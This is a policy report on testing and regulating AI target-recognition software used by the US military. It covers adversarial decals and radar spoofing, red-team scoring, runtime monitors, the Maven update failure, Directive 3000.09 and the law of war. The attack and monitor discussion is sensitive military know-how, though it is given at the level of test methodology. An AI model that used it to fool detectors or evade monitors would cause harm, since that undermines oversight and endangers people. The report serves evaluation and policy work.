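| Controls | The results without an attack and with a size-matched control |
| Adaptation | Whether the attacker knew about the defence and designed the attack to get past it |

The result of an attack test can depend heavily on its assumptions, such as how much the attacker knows. The radar reflectors simulated by Lemeire and colleagues worked far more often when the attacker knew the exact viewing angles. Testers should also count an attack as successful only if the model found the target when the attack was absent.

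A weak attack can make a model look safe. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked UPerNet-Swin-T, a transformer-based segmentation model, with full access to its weights, the decal succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for the control. After they changed how the program optimised the decal, the success rate rose to 5.9%. Testers who report that a defence works should therefore show that the same attack succeeds against a comparable model without the defence.

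For radar, testers should also specify where in the process the attack acts. Goodwin and colleagues altered the simulated radar signal before the software turned it into an image. Altering the signal is somewhat more realistic than changing pixels, though they did not simulate any object that would produce the altered signal.

It is pessimistic to assume that an attacker has full access to the model. The National Academies found that much of the research on attacks depends on this assumption, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with their usual protections. But an opponent might steal a model or recover one from a crashed drone, so tests with full access are still worth running alongside tests with less. According to DARPA, its SABER programme will measure the effect of access by giving its red team different amounts of information about each system.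 The red team must also consider several sensors at once.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explains how the programme will score its red team. For each attack, the programme calculates the share of the system's performance that remains, then adds the time and cost of producing the attack, with a weight for each. If an attack slowed a ground vehicle from 20 km/h to 5 km/h, the remaining share would be 0.25. A lower total means a more effective red team. In each nine-month exercise, the team will run four experiments and aim to be 40% more effective in the last than in the first.

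A single score is convenient for tracking the red team's progress, but a military buyer needs to see its three parts separately, because a cheap attack that slows a vehicle slightly could get the same score as an expensive one that stops it.

### Testing people and software together

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), published by the Pentagon's AI office, then called CDAO, sets out four levels of testing. Testers examine the model alone, then the model inside the larger system, then people using that system, and finally the system and its users together on realistic missions against realistic adversaries.

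Good results at the first level don't guarantee good results at the third. If a detector flags 90% of the targets and analysts accept 90% of those flags, the team finds 81%. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how many targets the same analysts would find in the same time without the software. The comparison should use several analysts because one person's decisions are correlated, as are frames of the same truck, so 1,000 decisions by two people provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

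Some of the images should also contain attacks. The National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. A test could measure whether analysts recognize a decoy as false and notice when the software misses a hidden launcher.

### Monitoring and retesting

Test results from before fielding go out of date. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) gives three reasons to keep testing a system after fielding: engineers update the software, the images it receives gradually change, and adversaries adapt to its weaknesses.

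A monitoring team can track how many of the system's flags analysts reject, and compare new images with the training images in viewing angle, season and sensor. To find targets the system missed, the team also needs to check unflagged images and use reports from other sources.

The Pentagon's guidebook also describes a monitor that runs alongside the model and assesses whether its answer on each input can be trusted. The monitor might check whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the answer. In either case, the system switches to a simpler but more dependable model, or to a person. Testers have to check the monitor too. If it passes too many images to a person, that person may become tired or inattentive.

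Each update needs a new test, as Maven's team found in 2019 or 2020. Every earlier update to one of its vision models had improved the results, but a new version did worse than the one before. The team tested it again with more images and got the same result. The team held the update back, even though users needed it immediately and the fault might have been in the test. It then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the new version enough. The vendor's model went into service only after more training and another test.

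The National Academies give no figures for the drop in performance. Their account is also partly an insider's, because their committee included Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which based its testing on experience from Maven. It is still a good example of why a buyer shouldn't rely on a vendor's own tests.

Testers should compare the old and new versions image by image. If the old version missed 30 of 300 launchers and the new one misses 24, those 24 might include ten that the old version found, all of them in snow. Maven's testers spent less time on small updates than on large ones, which is sensible when retraining is urgent. After overnight retraining, testers could at least run the new version on a small set of the most important images to catch the worst mistakes before morning.

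### What the Pentagon has built

The Pentagon's main shared set of tools for testing vision models is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Bennet (2022) reports in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that the Pentagon's AI office first asked companies for prototypes in November 2022, focusing on object detection and image classification. Kitware, one of the contractors, writes in *CDAO JATIC* that different military programmes had previously built their own tools, with little assurance that these would work together.

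JATIC's tools measure a model's performance and robustness. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* says they also help testers reproduce and trace results. One of the tools, HEART, contains selected attacks and defences from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that DARPA's GARD programme supported. HEART has a version for people who write little code.

Shared tools let testers run the same attack on two vendors' models, but they can't supply images from an unfamiliar battlefield.

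Testers also need access to the model. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many testing methods from research are inadequate for defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A government tester without the weights can't run a white-box attack, and one without a list of the training images can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on images of the test site. Contracts can guarantee this access in advance, but Maven never fully resolved its terms on performance and intellectual property.

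The National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Each project devised its own, although most followed sound commercial practice. The committee recommended permanent red teams, tests based on the weaknesses those teams find, and monitors on fielded systems. As far as the committee knew, no major Air Force acquisition programme had yet taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

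The Pentagon has since published its guidebook and started SABER, but progress on realistic attack tests seems slow. Bastian, who runs SABER, told prospective contractors in March 2025 that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist" and that the Pentagon had no test ground for it. He was making the case for his own programme, but the lack of published field results supports his claim.

Physical tests also need realistic targets. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), recommends that ranges have enough movable replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with accurate radar reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys. The recommendation concerns testing against air defences, but the replicas would also suit tests of target recognition. The office also plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected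 testing, and says that measuring the risks of AI requires more expertise in software and data analysis.

### What testing can't settle

Testers can't collect images of a vehicle that an opponent has never shown. They can simulate this case by leaving a known type out of the training images, then checking whether the software flags it as unfamiliar or confidently misidentifies it. This can reveal a weakness, but the real vehicle may differ from the known ones in a way nobody thought to test.

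New countermeasures pose the same difficulty, because a test could have included bombers covered in tyres only if someone had already thought of that tactic. The National Academies concluded that defences designed for known attacks don't work against novel ones, and that some backdoors may escape the best available tests until an opponent uses the trigger. Testers can respond by inviting people who didn't build the system to attack it, and by measuring how quickly engineers can correct a new failure.

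The most relevant results are also often secret, which limits what outsiders can learn from testing. Part of SABER's work is classified, with good reason, since an opponent who knew the conditions in which a detector fails could use them to hide. But secrecy can conceal a poor test as well as a weak model. NGA says that its models match or exceed human performance. Without knowing how many vehicles, places and sensors were tested, outsiders can't tell whether that claim rests on thousands of independent trials or on thousands of pictures of a few trucks.

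## What do the rules require, and what more could reasonably be asked?

American policy requires AI-enabled weapons to work against opponents who adapt to them. It requires much less of software that finds targets but leaves people to decide whether to attack. The law of war applies to any resulting attack but sets no maximum error rate for the software. The European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems.

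### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

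Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how the operator defines the target. A missile sent to hunt for any T-72 would be autonomous, because "any T-72" is a type of target rather than a specific group, such as a particular column of tanks. A missile whose seeker finds its own target at the end of the flight can still count as semi-autonomous, but its users must fire it in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets they chose.

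Weapons of both kinds must be tested realistically "against adaptive adversaries". Designers must make any AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the directive lists decoys, jamming and tampering with the supply chain among the causes of failure. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly with new data. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but gives no maximum error rate, leaving officials to decide what is acceptable.

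An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. It needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

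The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although a former official wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version did. The senior review may rarely have mattered. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

The directive applies only to weapon systems. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. The Maven Smart System carries no weapons, but staff can choose targets and order strikes with it, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the directive covers it.

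The directive applies to Maven only if it is part of a weapon system. In that case, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous, because that category includes software that shows potential targets to operators or ranks the ones they have selected, as long as an operator makes the choice. It would then have to meet the directive's testing rules but would not need the senior review.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would apply testing rules at the point where a wrong label can first do harm. But Maven also handles logistics and routine reports for more than 100,000 people, and a rule that covered the whole platform could require weapons tests for a change to a supply form. Attaching the requirements to particular uses of the software would be more practical.

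In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) acknowledges disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is but argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

Some rules do apply to triage software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, state that all its AI should have well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life, but they don't specify how well it must perform.

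### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. No new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have made unpublished changes, but the 2023 text is still the best available guide to the rules in force.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI is robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for target recognition. When Liu and colleagues moved ten radar networks from open ground to new scenes, the best was right only 34% of the time.

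The memorandum also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, an AI test range. Officials may classify the methods, so outsiders might never learn whether the tests include attacks. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and revoked some of its restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

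A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a rewritten directive would prevent friendly fire. His questions covered weapons and the recommendations of decision-support software. Gallego (2026) warned that an opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing American troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases. Most research on attacks assumes that the opponent wants to hide something or make the other side waste ammunition. In Gallego's scenario, the opponent would need only one well-chosen mistake, so a low average error rate would offer little reassurance.

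### What the law of war adds

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each country that has joined the protocol to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A missile with a new seeker clearly needs such a review. Governments can disagree about software that only sorts images, because the protocol doesn't define "means" or "method". The case for a review is stronger if the software's output goes straight into a list of proposed targets.

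The United States has not ratified the protocol. Directive 3000.09 nevertheless requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

A lawyer can't judge a weapon without knowing what it will do, and what a classifier does depends on the surroundings. Shaya's network did well on open ground and badly in new scenes, so a legal review that relied on the open-ground result would be a poor basis for using it in a town.

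For each attack, Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on it to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. A headquarters under missile attack can do less checking than one planning next week's strikes. Better software may raise the standard. If an analyst can open last week's picture of a building with two clicks, a commander would struggle to argue that looking at it was not feasible.

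In cases of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or a house is not in military use. A high confidence score doesn't remove that doubt, because the score may be badly calibrated, and even a perfect score for "truck" doesn't show who is driving.

### British, NATO and European rules

The UK's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, so it applies to a British triage tool even if the tool isn't considered a weapon. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording leaves a lot to whoever decides what is appropriate.

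Under NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, AI should be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable, governable and checked for bias. The reliability principle, much like the Pentagon's, calls for testing within well-defined uses. The principles guide member states but don't give NATO a way to withdraw a bad detector from a national army.

An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American, British and NATO wordings and finds that all three rest on the same body of law. Formal doctrine does not yet provide procedures for individual units, so the article drafts five, which an analyst could act on much more easily than the word "appropriate".

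The EU's AI Act is stricter than any of these policies for the systems it covers, but Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armed forces. If a company also sells its vehicle detector to a police force, the Act can apply to the police version. A European army that wants evidence about the military version has to ask for it in the contract or rely on national rules.

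### NGA's accreditation scheme

In August 2024, NGA began to pilot a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Accounts from 2026 described a 90-day process.

It is unclear from public descriptions whether the accreditors try to fool a model or only check its accuracy and documentation. The two would give very different assurance, because a detector could have excellent documentation and score well on unfamiliar airfields but still miss every launcher under a certain kind of net.

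Ninety days is reasonable for a new model but far too long for an urgent update. Maven's engineers retrained models overnight after Russia invaded Ukraine. If every retrained model had to repeat the full process, analysts would have to use the old model, which couldn't cope with snow, for three months. Accreditors could instead approve the retraining procedure in advance and require a short test of each update. They should repeat the attack tests soon afterwards, because a change that helps in snow might make the model easier to fool in other ways.

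NGA could say publicly whether accreditation includes attack tests and still withhold the results. An opponent would learn little from knowing that a test had taken place.

### Fewer testers and a bill in Congress

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) checks whether major systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and end its contractor support, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's next budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

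The Pentagon's operational test office is useful because it doesn't build or buy the systems it judges, even though other parts of the Pentagon also test AI and shared software can save some labour. This independence matters because a vendor may not test its own system enough, as happened with an updated Maven model that performed worse than its predecessor.

Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would give the shrinking office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adversaries who adapt. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. A separate provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding essential military skills.

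The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave more of the details to the department. None of these provisions was law at the start of December. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December.

### Does speed save lives or multiply mistakes?

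Hegseth told senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the Maven Smart System "revolutionary" and said that it does work previously spread over eight or nine systems, according to ABC 17 News. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

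The best argument on this side compares the software with what would happen without it. Nobody reviewed the footage from some drones before Project Maven, and soldiers in one comparison misidentified about one tank in six. A missile launcher that leaves its hiding place for half an hour may fire before a tired staff finds it. People could then die because of the delay, and a count of the software's errors would not include their deaths.

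Some advocates of stronger safeguards accept much of this. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges a serious case for AI in targeting and says that faster decisions can significantly affect the outcome of a fight. In a separate 2026 letter, the group still asked Congress to write human control over lethal decisions into law, quoting Vice President Vance's view that such decisions "must be made by humans and not machines".

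Critics reply that a human decision made in seconds can be worth very little. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* argues that errors can pass undetected from one system to the next, and that people have less chance of catching them as the systems speed up. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that the rapid deployment of untested AI could cause "excessive civilian harm" (Wilkins, *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*).

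Software that is more accurate than people can still increase the total number of mistakes if staff use it to choose more targets. Suppose, using invented error rates, that staff working without it could choose 1,300 targets in a campaign and got 3% of them wrong, or 39. With the software, they choose 13,000 and get 1% wrong, or 130. Whether the second campaign is worse depends on what the extra 11,700 strikes achieved and whether they shortened the war, and testing a classifier can't establish either.

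A shared model can also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used. Ten analysts may each misjudge a few trucks, but they probably won't all misjudge the same ones. If the model misclassifies a certain timber truck as a launcher, every headquarters that uses it may get the same false report.

The argument for speed is strongest for targets that are moving or about to fire, and weak for a building that has been on a list for years. The first-day strike on a school in Iran reportedly relied on outdated intelligence, and spending an extra hour checking a fixed site would usually do little harm. Commanders could also use the time that software saves on searching to check targets more carefully. Whether they do is a matter of policy, and a quota of decisions per hour discourages it.

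David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This test is useful for weapons but less useful for triage, where a detector can determine the outcome without controlling the kill chain, because an analyst can't assess a launcher the detector never shows them.

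The dispute over fully autonomous weapons is narrower. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract limits suggests the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons may prove critical for defence but that frontier AI is not yet reliable enough to run them. It adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Amodei's judgement concerns large general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether a small detector trained to find ships is reliable enough for an anti-ship missile.

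### Requirements that rise with the stakes

A detector that sorts a search queue can do harm by causing people to miss a target, but it can't trigger a strike. Using the same detector's label as a reason to attack requires stronger evidence that the detector is reliable. The table lists what a buyer could ask for at each level of reliance, and each column adds to the requirements to its left.

| | Ordering a search queue | Nominating a target | Supporting an engagement |
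|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Miss rates in unfamiliar places and on unfamiliar vehicles | Error rates for each target type, with analysts and software working together | Trials of the whole weapon, with an upper bound on wrong engagements |
| Attack tests | Nets, paint and patches that hide targets | Decoys and misleading patterns, made by testers who know the defences | Field tests by an independent red team, some with full access to the model |
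| Independent confirmation | Other reports of activity in areas the software calls empty | A source that could contradict the label | A different kind of sensor, or tight limits on area and time |
| Human review | Regular checks of unflagged images | A judgement from the original image, with time to reject the label | Approval of the specific target, and a way to abort if there is a data link |
| Records | Model version, threshold and area searched | Image, score, decision and time taken | Sensor data and the result of the strike |

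For a search queue, the main requirement should be an accurately reported miss rate rather than a very low one. A detector that finds 70% of launchers is still useful if nobody would otherwise open the images. But its users need to know that it misses 30%, so that they don't report an area as clear when the detector finds nothing. The National Academies has recommended permanent red teams and monitoring for Air Force AI, and both would suit this use.

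The agency could measure the miss rate with little extra work by mixing images of known targets into the normal flow. If it added 300 and the software flagged 270, analysts would spend about two and a quarter hours checking those flags at 30 seconds each. The system would have to remove the test images before anyone could mistake them for real reports. Collecting fresh images of the right vehicles in snow, woodland and towns would take more work than checking the flags.

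A target nomination should get an independent second opinion. The Senate committee has proposed the records, and research cited by Kahn and colleagues supports asking reviewers to verify an answer independently. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that current tests of AI provide little evidence of how people use it under time pressure and within a chain of command. Some trials should therefore put analysts under realistic deadlines, with a superior waiting for the answer.

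Militaries could staff an extra five-minute check of each target even in a large war. In the campaign against Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. Checking each of them would take about 28 hours of work a day, or four people on eight-hour shifts. The actual workload would be higher, since staff also review targets they reject.

Such a check would still limit the pace of decisions. Twenty people who spent five minutes on each decision could make 240 an hour, and reaching the 1,000 that Army leaders want would take at least 84. Waiting for a second source could be a bigger drawback than the extra staff, because the next satellite pass may be hours away and a launcher can leave before then. A commander could skip the wait for a target that poses an immediate threat, but should have to record why.

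Directive 3000.09 already requires much of what the table lists for engagements. Its main gap is that a semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior review even if its seeker makes the final identification. The directive could reasonably require an outside review of the test evidence for any seeker that can switch to a different object after launch. The Senate committee's draft would add human supervision, ways to stop an engagement and the repository of near misses.

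These tests are expensive. If each trial cost a hypothetical $50,000, the 300 faultless trials needed to claim an error rate of at most 1% would cost $15 million for one set of conditions. Testers can save money by carrying the seeker on an aircraft and recording which targets it would have selected, instead of firing the missile. They would still need some live shots to check the rest of the weapon.

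Requiring a second sensor to confirm each target also means that more targets are missed. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar, requiring both to agree lowered the share of targets found from 80% with one sensor to 64%, so an army would need about a quarter more attempts to hit the same number of targets. That may be acceptable near a town but not against a missile boat in open water, where there are few bystanders and a missed target can fire back.

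In an emergency, a commander may have good reason to use a model before testing is complete. A waiver could allow this for a fixed period and in a named area. It should not suspend record-keeping, because the records would be the only way to find out afterwards how the model had performed.
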